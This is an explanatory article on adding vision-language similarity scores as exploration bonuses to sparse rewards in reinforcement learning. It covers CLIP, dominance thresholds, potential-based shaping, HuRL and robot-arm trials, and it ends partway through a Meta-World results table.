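# Image-text similarity as an exploration bonus alongside a sparse task reward

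## Sparse rewards and the idea of a similarity bonus

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures how well it does. For many tasks, the only reward that engineers can define easily is a single point for success, so a program that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. One proposed remedy is a similarity bonus. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and their captions, scores how well the program's current camera image matches a written description of the task, and the program receives that score as a small extra reward. The bonus is meant to help the program reach its first successes sooner. Because the score measures success only crudely, the point for success stays in place and still defines the task. In trials, the raw score has often done no better than the success reward alone,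 but several modified uses of it have helped.

### Learning from reward

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, it gives every action a probability. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

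G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.37 to the return at step 100 and 0.13 at step 200, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing earlier. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

A sparse task reward is zero except on success, where it is usually 1. It is easy to write down, but Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) point out in *PixL2R* that it gives the agent no learning signal until it reaches the goal. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing returns and making the actions that led to higher ones more likely. Before the first success, every return is zero, whether the robot's gripper stopped a centimetre short of the handle or moved around at the far end of the table. Neither episode's actions become more likely, so the agent keeps exploring at random.

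How long an agent goes without a reward depends on luck and on the amount of training. Goyal and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes of the maximum length. If random movement solved a task once in 10,000 episodes, about nine in ten such runs would end without a success.

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a standard example. The player has to cross platforms and ladders and get past a skull to reach a key, which brings the first points. Falling or touching the skull is fatal. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the learning algorithm A3C still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. The same researchers then rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked places in the room, and it got farther. Such hand-made rewards need design and tuning for every new task, and often require exact object positions that a real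 robot does not have, so a sentence is much easier to supply.

### Scoring an image against a sentence

Most similarity bonuses rely on CLIP or a descendant of it. OpenAI released CLIP with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The two lists have the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in the same space.

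The usual measure of how well they match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image (or a short video) and a text. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores their lengths as vectors.

CLIP acquired its embeddings through contrastive training on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, each training step takes a batch of N pairs and considers all N × N combinations of image and text. Training pushes up the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N wrong ones. In a batch of four, that means four combinations to pull together and twelve to push apart. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification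 For Robot Manipulation?*, write the loss for pair k, with image embedding i_k and text embedding t_k, as

L_k = −log [ exp(i_k·t_k/τ) / Σₙ exp(i_k·t_n/τ) ] − log [ exp(i_k·t_k/τ) / Σₙ exp(i_n·t_k/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant. The first term is small when image k fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions in the batch, and the second when caption k fits its own image better than the other images. Nothing in this formula concerns time or progress. CLIP can become very good at telling a picture of a window from a picture of a door without its score rising steadily as a gripper approaches a window handle.

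### The combined reward, step by step

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, give the combined reward in its usual form:

r = r_task + ρ · r_similarity

Here r_task is the sparse task reward, r_similarity is the similarity score of the current image, and the bonus weight ρ sets how much the score counts. The product ρ · r_similarity is the similarity bonus.

Take a simulated robot arm with the instruction "open the window". The instruction does not change, so the program computes its text embedding once, before training. Each step then goes as follows (the scores are invented for illustration):

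1. The policy chooses a small movement of the gripper.
2. The simulator carries out the movement and renders a camera image.
3. CLIP's image network turns the image into an embedding, and the program computes its cosine similarity with the stored text embedding. Suppose the result is 0.24.
4. The simulator checks whether the window is open. It is not, so the task reward is 0.
5. With ρ = 0.05, the value in Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the agent receives 0 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012.
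6. The learning algorithm uses this reward to update the policy.

If a later movement brings the gripper to the handle and the score rises to 0.27, the agent receives 0.0135. The difference of 0.0015 is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for success, but until the first success, only such differences distinguish one step's reward from another's. The policy does not need the image. In most of Fu and colleagues' experiments, it receives a compact description of the simulator's state, and only the vision-language model processes the image.

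A value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the task reward and the scale of the score. In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026), success earns 100 points, so the same ρ would make the bonus a hundred times weaker relative to the task reward than if success earned 1 point. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a study of agents in the video game Minecraft, gives +1 for obtaining the target item. The program averages the score over 50 steps, subtracts 21, multiplies the remainder by 0.005, and gives a bonus only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. An average score of 25 would earn a bonus of 0.02.

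The wording of the text also matters. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone and found that "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]". They guess that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe how things look rather than what to do. If they are right, "open the window" is not an ideal text for the score.

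### Test beds and learning algorithms

A few simulated environments recur in the experiments:

- Meta-World has a Sawyer robot arm that handles everyday objects such as a faucet, a window or a coffee machine. The agent controls the gripper's position in three dimensions and the force of its grip.
- Franka Kitchen puts a Franka arm in a kitchen, where it turns burner knobs and opens a microwave, a hinged door and a sliding door.
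- RLBench is a collection of about a hundred tasks for a simulated robot arm.
- MiniGrid consists of small two-dimensional grid rooms in which the agent finds keys, opens doors and reaches a target square.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with resources to gather and tools to make.
- *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms in its first level alone, with few rewards among them.

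Most of this work uses one of two learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gathers experience with the current policy, updates the policy, and then discards the experience. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) describes how PPO limits the size of each update. It takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the algorithm gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% more likely in one update. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly, and it gives the agent a small reward for keeping its behaviour varied. The difference matters when success is rare, because SAC can use one success in many updates, whereas PPO soon discards it.

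### From language-based shaping to CLIP scores

Before CLIP, researchers who wanted a bonus based on language had to train the scoring model themselves. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for *Montezuma's Revenge*. They kept a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and added a weighted language reward. Their model compared the instruction with how often the agent had taken each action, without using the screen image. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", it gave higher scores to runs with many jumps and many moves to the left. With this added reward, the average number of completed episodes over 500,000 steps rose from 903 to 1,529. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and slower on one. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping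 in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the model, and their agent completed tasks in the same game even more often.

*PixL2R*, a year after the first study, used pixels instead of action counts. Its network took as input video from three cameras in Meta-World and descriptions from crowd workers. To create mismatched training pairs in scenes with several objects, the researchers paired the video with a description of a different object in the same scene, so that the network could not rely only on which objects were present. Adding the language reward to the sparse reward worked better than the sparse reward alone (p = 0.007). The test covered the 16 of 39 scenarios in which a hand-written dense reward had significantly outperformed the sparse one, so it measured the benefit only where a better reward was known to help.

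These results are encouraging, but the scoring models were trained on labelled examples from the same environment. Both studies led by Goyal also used the discounted change in the score from step to step as the bonus, instead of the score itself. This method is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

In principle, CLIP removed the need to train a scorer, but it did poorly in an early test in Minecraft. In *MineDojo* (2022), agents trained with the original CLIP failed every time on all eight tasks that had a success reward. These included fighting a spider, where agents trained with the success reward alone succeeded in 47.8% of trials. The researchers suspect that Minecraft's creatures look too unlike real animals. *MineDojo* also describes a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 640,000 pairs of Minecraft video clips and transcripts. With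 its score added to the success reward, agents hunted a cow successfully in 83.5% of trials, against 0.3% with the success reward alone.

Other groups dropped the task reward altogether. Cui and colleagues trained an agent on a fixed set of Franka Kitchen recordings, using similarity to goal photographs from the internet as the reward. The policy reached 91% of expert performance, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the recordings. Text worked far worse than photographs. When CLIP ranked frames by their match to a written goal, 9.8% of the top 25 showed the finished task, slightly below the 11.4% expected from random picks. With internet photographs, the figure was 60.7%.

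Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, also assumed no access to environment rewards. They found that the plain CLIP score rose as a pendulum swung upright. For the description "yellow object close to a blue object", the score rose as the objects approached each other but dipped when they were closest. They eventually retrained the model on automatically generated captions describing the objects' positions.

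*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) addressed CLIP's failure to account for time. It trained a CLIP-style model on videos of people working in kitchens, with an objective that makes similarity to the goal rise as the video progresses. A planner chose the robot's actions using this similarity score as its only reward. On Meta-World, the planner succeeded 29.7% of the time with LIV, compared with 18.2% with CLIP. Further training LIV on data from that environment raised its success rate to 55.2%.

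*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) is usually, but mistakenly, cited for the combined reward. It starts from a decision problem "without a reward function", and CLIP supplies the only reward. Baumli and colleagues likewise used the true reward only for evaluation. Yet Fu and colleagues credit both papers with adding the CLIP score to a sparse task reward, citing the Baumli paper under the name of a co-author, Chan. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat the attribution in *MARVL*. In their own list of baselines, Fu and colleagues correctly describe the Rocamonde method as one without the task reward.

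| Work | Year | What the score compares | Task reward during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 2019 | Action counts and text | Kept |
| Goyal and colleagues (*PixL2R*) | 2020 | Video and text | Kept |
| *MineDojo* | 2022 | Video and text | Kept where one existed |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022 | Image and goal photograph | None |
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues | 2022 | Image and text | None |
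| Ma and colleagues | 2023 | Image and text | None |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | 2023 | Image and text | None |
| Baumli and colleagues | 2023 | Image and text | None |
| Fu and colleagues | 2024 | Image and text | Kept |

Rocamonde and colleagues used the similarity score to define tasks, and taught a simulated humanoid five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, from one-sentence descriptions. Fu and colleagues tried the same method on ten Meta-World tasks, and it solved none of them. The success with the humanoid leaves open whether the score helps an agent that already has a correct but sparse reward. Even a score too inaccurate to define a task might point such an agent in a useful direction. But one that is good enough to produce a kneeling pose might add nothing, or do harm, when success depends on touching a handle.

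### Three ways of adding the score

Researchers have combined vision-language models with a task reward in three ways. The most direct is to add the bonus to the task reward during task training, as in the formula above. The agent then learns from both rewards at once, so any error in the similarity score affects the policy that has to solve the task.

Another option is to train the agent first with the similarity score and without the task reward, then on the task reward alone. LAMP, a 2023 method by Adeniji and colleagues, works this way. Errors in the score can still give the agent bad habits at the start, but they no longer affect the reward once task training begins.

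The embeddings can also be used without judging success, to compute a novelty bonus that rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen, whatever the task. Raw pixels are a poor measure of novelty because a flicker of light changes many pixels, while opening a drawer may change few. Differences between image-text embeddings are closer to what a person would call a different scene. However, a novelty bonus does not guide the agent toward the task's goal. Mahmoudieh and colleagues' baselines included a curiosity-driven agent that did not use CLIP's embeddings. It learned to push two pucks together, as the task required, and then began learning to push them apart.

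## Theory: when an added reward changes the best policy

Adding a similarity bonus changes the total reward that training maximises. If the bonus is large enough, the policy with the highest total may never finish the task. This depends on the bonus weight ρ, the discount factor γ, and what happens after a success. Potential-based shaping, another form of bonus, prevents this problem but does not guarantee that the agent learns faster.

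### Dominance

Dominance is the case where the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus is not one that maximises the task reward. Write J_task(π) for the expected return of policy π from the task reward alone, and J_sim(π) for its expected discounted sum of similarity scores. Training with the bonus searches for the policy that maximises

J_task(π) + ρ · J_sim(π)

If that policy has a lower J_task than some other policy, the bonus dominates.

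Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A gripper hovers next to a window handle, γ is 0.99, and the camera image scores 0.30 for as long as the gripper stays there. One more movement would open the window, which pays 1 and ends the episode. If the gripper hovers forever, its bonus adds up to

0.30ρ · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.30ρ / (1 − 0.99) = 30ρ

Finishing is worth 1, ignoring the small bonus for the final image, so not finishing is better whenever ρ is above about 0.033. Comparing a single step of delay gives the same threshold. Delaying success by one step lowers its value by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, while hovering for that step adds 0.30ρ. The best policy therefore delays forever when ρ is above the threshold, because the bonus exceeds the loss at every step, and finishes at once when ρ is below it.

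For a success reward R and a score s, the threshold is ρ = (1 − γ)R/s. With γ = 0.999, it drops to 0.0033 because the agent gives more weight to later bonuses. With R = 100, it rises to 3.3. A time limit of 100 steps reduces the value of hovering to about 19ρ and raises the threshold to 0.053. Risk lowers the threshold. If half of all attempts to open the window jam it for good and end the episode, an attempt is worth only 0.5 on average, and the threshold halves. Distance from the goal also lowers the threshold. Suppose the agent can earn 0.30 per step in a pose 200 steps from success, but nothing on the way to the goal. Success is then worth only 0.13 from that pose, and a ρ of 0.0045 is enough to keep the agent there.

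Much of the 0.30 may be unrelated to the task. Suppose any picture of this table and window scores at least 0.25. The full 0.30 still counts in favour of hovering, because success ends the episode and stops the bonus. Subtracting 0.25 from every score would reduce the value of hovering to 5ρ and raise the threshold to 0.2.

If the episode continues after success, the agent keeps collecting the bonus, and only the difference between the scores before and after matters. Suppose the open window scores 0.25, a little less than the hovering gripper. A drop like this is realistic, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues' score dipped when the two objects were closest together. The thresholds are then:

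| After success | Value of finishing | Value of hovering | Hovering is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends; success pays 1 | 1 | 30ρ | ρ > 0.033 |
| The episode continues; success pays 1 once | 1 + 25ρ | 30ρ | ρ > 0.2 |
| The episode continues; success pays 1 at every step | 100 + 25ρ | 30ρ | ρ > 20 |

If the open window scored 0.30 or more, no weight would make hovering better in an episode that continues. Fu and colleagues' main experiments used ρ = 0.05, which is above the threshold in the first row and far below the thresholds in the other two. So a value of ρ that is safe in one simulator can be unsafe in another that differs only in when it ends an episode.

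### The bicycle

This problem predates vision-language models. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When rewarded for progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward while moving closer and received no penalty while moving away.

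Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different version, with a bonus for balancing. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, the accumulated bonus can outweigh the reward for arriving, as with the hovering gripper. The slides also describe a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting the ball and can earn more from touching it than from scoring.

The Minecraft rule described earlier gives a bonus only for a new maximum score, so riding in circles would earn nothing. But the rule can still be exploited. Because the size of each bonus depends on the score itself rather than on how much it increased, a slow climb through many small maxima earns more than a quick one.

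### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. In the form they proposed, a function Φ, called the potential, gives each state a number. The agent then receives, on top of the task reward,

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

For a similarity bonus, Φ can be the current image's similarity score multiplied by a weight. The agent then receives a positive reward when the score rises and a negative one when it falls.

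The proof takes a few lines. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the added rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over N steps, the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate states cancel out, so it makes no difference how often the agent visited a high-scoring one. A loop that returns to its starting state after 50 steps adds 0.605Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀), which is negative whenever Φ(s₀) is positive. In an episode that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

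The same holds from any state onward. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Shaping changes this return to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action remains the best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, notes that this shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal after shaping.

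Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward not of this form, except rescaling by a positive factor, can make a suboptimal policy the best one in some environment. An ordinary similarity bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as the thresholds above show, but being sure requires some knowledge of the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to a full description of the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

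*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) scales its potential by 0.9, so the hovering gripper's score of 0.30 gives Φ = 0.27. The potential of the final state is 0. Each step of waiting then gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.27 − 0.27 = −0.0027, and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −0.27. Finishing gives 1 + 0 − 0.27 = 0.73. The difference between finishing and waiting forever is 1, the same as with the task reward alone, and it would be 1 for any other value of Φ.

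### Conditions

The proof leaves a remainder, γᴺΦ(s_N), when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this remainder can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. In the paper's example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the state with no task reward.

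Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but he later points out that this only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end. Setting the final state's potential to zero fixes this, because the last shaping reward then subtracts the potential the agent had built up. The same fix applies when a time limit ends the episode. A state where one episode ends can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

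The potential must also be a function of the state. A score for a single image usually meets this condition in a simulator, but a score for the last 16 frames meets it only if the state includes those frames. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert bonuses that depend on the agent's history, as many novelty bonuses do, into potential-based form.

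Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the best policy. This matters if the scoring model is fine-tuned while the agent learns. The shaping terms still cancel if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state has the same value that was used when it arrived. Algorithms that store past steps need extra care, so Müller and Kudenko recompute all the stored shaping rewards each time they update the potential.

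The size of the potential does not affect which policy is best, but it does affect learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives bounds on the potential for tasks with a goal. If ordinary steps give a reward of 0, success gives 1 and the agent's initial value estimates are 0, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the hovering gripper has a potential of 3. Finishing then gives 1 − 3 = −2, while waiting one step gives only −0.03. Finishing is still the better policy, because waiting forever gives a discounted total of −3. But an agent that tries each action once sees −2 for finishing and −0.03 for waiting, so it learns at first to avoid the goal. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a similarity score with a weight below 1 stays within the upper bound.

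### Rewarding plain progress

It is tempting to leave out γ and reward the plain change, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, a system that trains a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress through a task, show what goes wrong. Over T steps, the discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

The states in between no longer cancel. Each of them pays (1 − γ)Φ, so the agent earns something for every step it spends in a high-scoring state. A short rearrangement makes the reason visible:

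Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The plain change equals potential-based shaping plus an ordinary bonus weighted by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 in the example. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent will move to a high-progress state and stay there.

The derivation is correct, but its conclusion also depends on leaving out the task reward and letting T go to infinity, which removes the last term. If success ends the episode with a progress of 1, that term favours finishing. With a success reward of 1 as well, waiting has little benefit for the hovering gripper, because its score does not change and waiting therefore earns 0. Even if the final potential is set to zero, finishing earns 1 − 0.30ρ, so waiting is better only when ρ is above 3.3, a hundred times the threshold for the raw bonus.

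The argument is much stronger when an action can fail. Suppose a robot is at an estimated progress of 0.95 and its final movement succeeds four times in ten. Success raises progress to 1 and earns a task reward of 1, while failure drops progress to 0 permanently. If the added reward is the plain change in progress, the attempt is worth 0.4 × 1.05 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.15, so standing still is better. With potential-based shaping, the attempt beats waiting by 0.4, as it does on the task reward alone. This fits Tan and colleagues' trials, where the success rate on three real-world tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the correct shaping, and robots stalled in "good-enough" states.

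Their system also gives the success reward automatically, as soon as the estimated progress reaches 0.95. Shaping therefore preserves the best policy for a reward that depends on the model. If the model wrongly estimates the progress at 0.95, the robot gets the success reward for an unfinished task, and no form of shaping can correct that.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Potential-based shaping leaves the discount factor alone, so the agent still has to work out the consequences of its actions over hundreds of steps. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten that span. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value V*(s), which is the expected return from state s under the best policy. In a task that pays 1 for success and ends, a state n steps from the goal has V* = γⁿ⁻¹. HuRL changes the reward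 and the discount factor together:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γ · h(next state) and γ̃ = λγ

The coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. In effect, the agent values the next state by a weighted average, with weight 1 − λ on the heuristic h and λ on its own estimate. At λ = 0 it uses only h, and at λ = 1 the problem is the original one. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is λγ = 0.891, so a reward 20 steps away is multiplied by about 0.10 instead of 0.82. The heuristic replaces the future reward that this heavier discounting removes. Errors in h distort the result, so Cheng and colleagues raise λ toward 1 during training.

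They split the agent's shortfall against the best policy into two parts. Regret is the loss from not having solved the changed problem fully. Bias is the loss from solving the changed problem instead of the real one. Their bound on the bias is

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ · (A + B)

where A is the discounted sum of V* − h along the route of the best policy, and B is the discounted sum of h − Ṽ* along the agent's own route. Ṽ* is the optimal value in the changed problem. A guess that is too low where the best policy goes increases A, and one that is too high where the agent goes increases B.

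The authors call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, at least one action satisfies

r + γ · h(next state) ≥ h(current state)

taking the average where the next state is uncertain. An improvable heuristic never exceeds Ṽ*, so B cannot be positive and only A remains.

A heuristic's trend can matter more than its accuracy, as the paper shows with a small example, a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. With λ = 0.5, the agent failed to find the best policy when its heuristic was the value function of a short-sighted policy. It succeeded with the value function of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earned even less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain as V* does. By the same reasoning, a similarity score need not estimate the distance to the goal correctly, as long as it rises along the way there.

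### Do overestimates harm more than underestimates?

A similarity score can err in two directions. A false positive reward is a bonus paid for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative reward is a bonus withheld from behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use the HuRL framework to argue that false positives do more harm. Their agents follow a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time, and receive a bonus for matching the current instruction. The argument runs as follows:

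1. A false positive makes the agent appear closer to the goal than it is, because it still has to go back and carry out the instruction. The heuristic therefore exceeds V*.
2. A single overestimate can break the improvable condition, which the authors call "pessimistic". If h(s) exceeds V*(s) while no next state is overestimated, no action can lead to enough value to justify h(s).
3. Without that condition, B may be positive. An agent drawn to falsely high states may then meet more of them, and the error can build up.
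4. False negatives keep the heuristic low, so B stays at or below zero and the bound on the bias holds.

The proof of the second step is sound. With V*(s) = 0.80 and h(s) = 0.90, the best action yields at most 0.80, which is less than 0.90.

The claim about false negatives is wrong, because underestimates can also break the improvability condition. Suppose that h(s) is correct at 0.80, but h is wrongly zero in every state the agent can reach next. The best action then yields 0, which is below 0.80, even though h never exceeds V*. Huang and colleagues treat "improvable" as if it meant "never too high". An improvable heuristic is never too high, but the reverse does not follow. Even where the condition holds, each further underestimate along the best route increases A and loosens the bound.

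The paper derives no bound for overestimates. It argues that none exists in closed form and describes how errors might accumulate, which is plausible but does not prove that overestimates cause more bias than underestimates. Cheng and colleagues give a bound that covers errors in both directions. If h differs from V* by at most ε everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, that is about 119ε, so an error of 0.01 already allows a bias larger than the entire success reward. The bound is too loose to settle which kind of error is worse. Their main theorem also implies that errors do harm only when they vary between states, because adding a constant to h changes nothing. A heuristic that is 0.2 too high everywhere therefore works as well as a correct one.

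The theorem also does not fully match the system it is supposed to describe. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues construct h by multiplying V* by a factor between 0 and 1. This h cannot exceed V*, so the overestimates central to the argument cannot occur. Their training procedure adds the bonus with a weight of (1 − β)γ, where β is their name for λ, but the update rule keeps the original discount factor γ, so the procedure is no longer HuRL.

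For the hovering gripper, with h = 0.30 and λ = 0.9, hovering forever is worth 0.099 × 0.30 / 0.109 = 0.27 under HuRL, well below the reward of 1 for success. With the same bonus and the original discount factor, it is worth 0.099 × 0.30 / 0.01 = 2.97, which exceeds that reward. The program caps the bonus at 2.0 per instruction and then moves on to the next one, so the gripper cannot keep collecting the bonus by hovering. The theorem does not cover this rule either.

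Other theory favours overestimates. Grześ cites work by Asmuth and colleagues on R-max, an algorithm that treats unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding until it has tried them often enough. R-max keeps its guarantee of thorough exploration if the potential is at or above V* in every state. An agent drawn to an overestimated state learns that it is worth less and moves on, but it may never visit an underestimated one.

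The choice between the two views depends on whether experience corrects the error. In R-max it does, but a raw similarity bonus gives the same false reward on every visit, so returning to the state increases the agent's total reward. Withholding a bonus can do only limited damage, because withholding it everywhere still leaves the agent with the sparse task reward. This difference is a better reason to fear false positives than the theorem is. Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error directly in experiments.

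### The random-walk argument for subgoals

Huang and colleagues also argue that rewards for intermediate steps speed up learning. They reason that a sparse reward gives the agent no direction to follow, so training changes the policy's parameters at random. A random walk needs about D² steps to cover a distance D. If subgoals divide the route, the agent needs only about the sum of the squares of the shorter distances. A distance of 100 takes about 10,000 steps without subgoals, but about 4 × 25² = 2,500 when divided into four equal parts. In general, dividing the route into k equal parts reduces the number of steps by a factor of k.

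The calculation measures how far a random walk gets, but the agent has to reach a particular place. These tasks differ even in two dimensions, and a policy network has thousands of parameters, each of them a dimension. In three or more dimensions, a random walk may never come near a given point. Its chance of ever reaching a small target is roughly (r/D)^(d−2), where r is the target's radius, D is the starting distance from it, and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the distance makes success 256 times as likely. Subgoals could therefore help far more than the paper's formula implies, but the formula does not follow from the calculation.

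In any case, it is doubtful that the parameters follow a random walk. When all returns are zero, the basic policy-gradient update is also zero, so the parameters do not move, and the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to how long random exploration takes.

The argument also assumes that the subgoals lie roughly on a direct route. If two subgoal stretches are 80 long each and the direct distance is 100, the sum of squares is 12,800, compared with 10,000 without subgoals. Instructions can take such detours in practice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a novelty bonus and no instructions found a shortcut that the walkthrough had missed. Finally, the proof is about an all-or-nothing reward for completing a subgoal, whereas a raw similarity score gives a small reward in almost every state.

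### What invariance does not guarantee

Dominance and invariance concern the best policy, which a real agent may never find. Before its first success, the agent has no evidence that success is rewarded. Even at ρ = 0.001, far below the threshold, hovering is worth 0.03, which may be more than anything else the agent has tried. The agent can settle on hovering even though finishing the task would be worth more than thirty times as much. Keeping ρ below the threshold makes finishing better than hovering, but the agent still has to discover this by exploring.

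Potential-based shaping weakens such traps, because the agent no longer gains by waiting, but it does not ensure fast learning. In many algorithms it is equivalent to adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates and then training on the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko tested how much the initial estimates matter on a 25-by-25 grid, using V* itself as the potential. This is the best guidance a potential can give, because every optimal action then receives a reward of exactly 0 and every other action receives less. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or at 1 still had not converged after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to become stable, and a starting value of 0.01 solved that problem. Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant instead, though this can distort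 the incentives for ending an episode.

Shaping can also penalize slow progress. When the potential is positive, the shaping reward is negative whenever the potential rises by less than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose a gripper's score is used directly as the potential and climbs from 0.24 to 0.27 over 20 equal steps. The first step raises the score by 0.0015 and earns a shaping reward of −0.0009. Standing still would earn −0.0024, so the two actions are still ranked correctly. But an agent whose estimates start at zero first learns that moving toward the handle is bad, and it may try something else.

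Published results with hand-made or learned potentials are mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that SAC did worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward, which they attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only a marginal gain in learning speed on a humanoid robot, though the shaping was much less sensitive to its weight than ordinary bonuses were. An agent that stops training after 500,000 steps can end up with a worse policy than it would have learned without the potential. Müller and Kudenko write that errors in a potential can only reduce the gain in sample efficiency and cannot worsen the learned policy, but this is true only of the policy an agent would reach with unlimited training.

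## Trials that add the raw score to the task reward

The most direct test of a similarity bonus is to train the same agent with and without it. Fu and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm, and Huang and colleagues did it in three games. In both trials the bonus rarely helped and often lowered performance. Two earlier studies led by Goyal found clear gains, but their scoring models, form of bonus and tasks were different.

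### Ten tasks for a robot arm

Fu and colleagues trained SAC agents on ten Meta-World tasks for a million steps each, with five random seeds per task. They set the bonus weight to 0.05 and gave each task one short instruction, such as "Open a drawer." The score came from either LIV, the model trained on kitchen videos, or the original CLIP. The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task.

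| Task | Sparse reward alone | With LIV score | With CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a puck | 0% | 0% | 0% |
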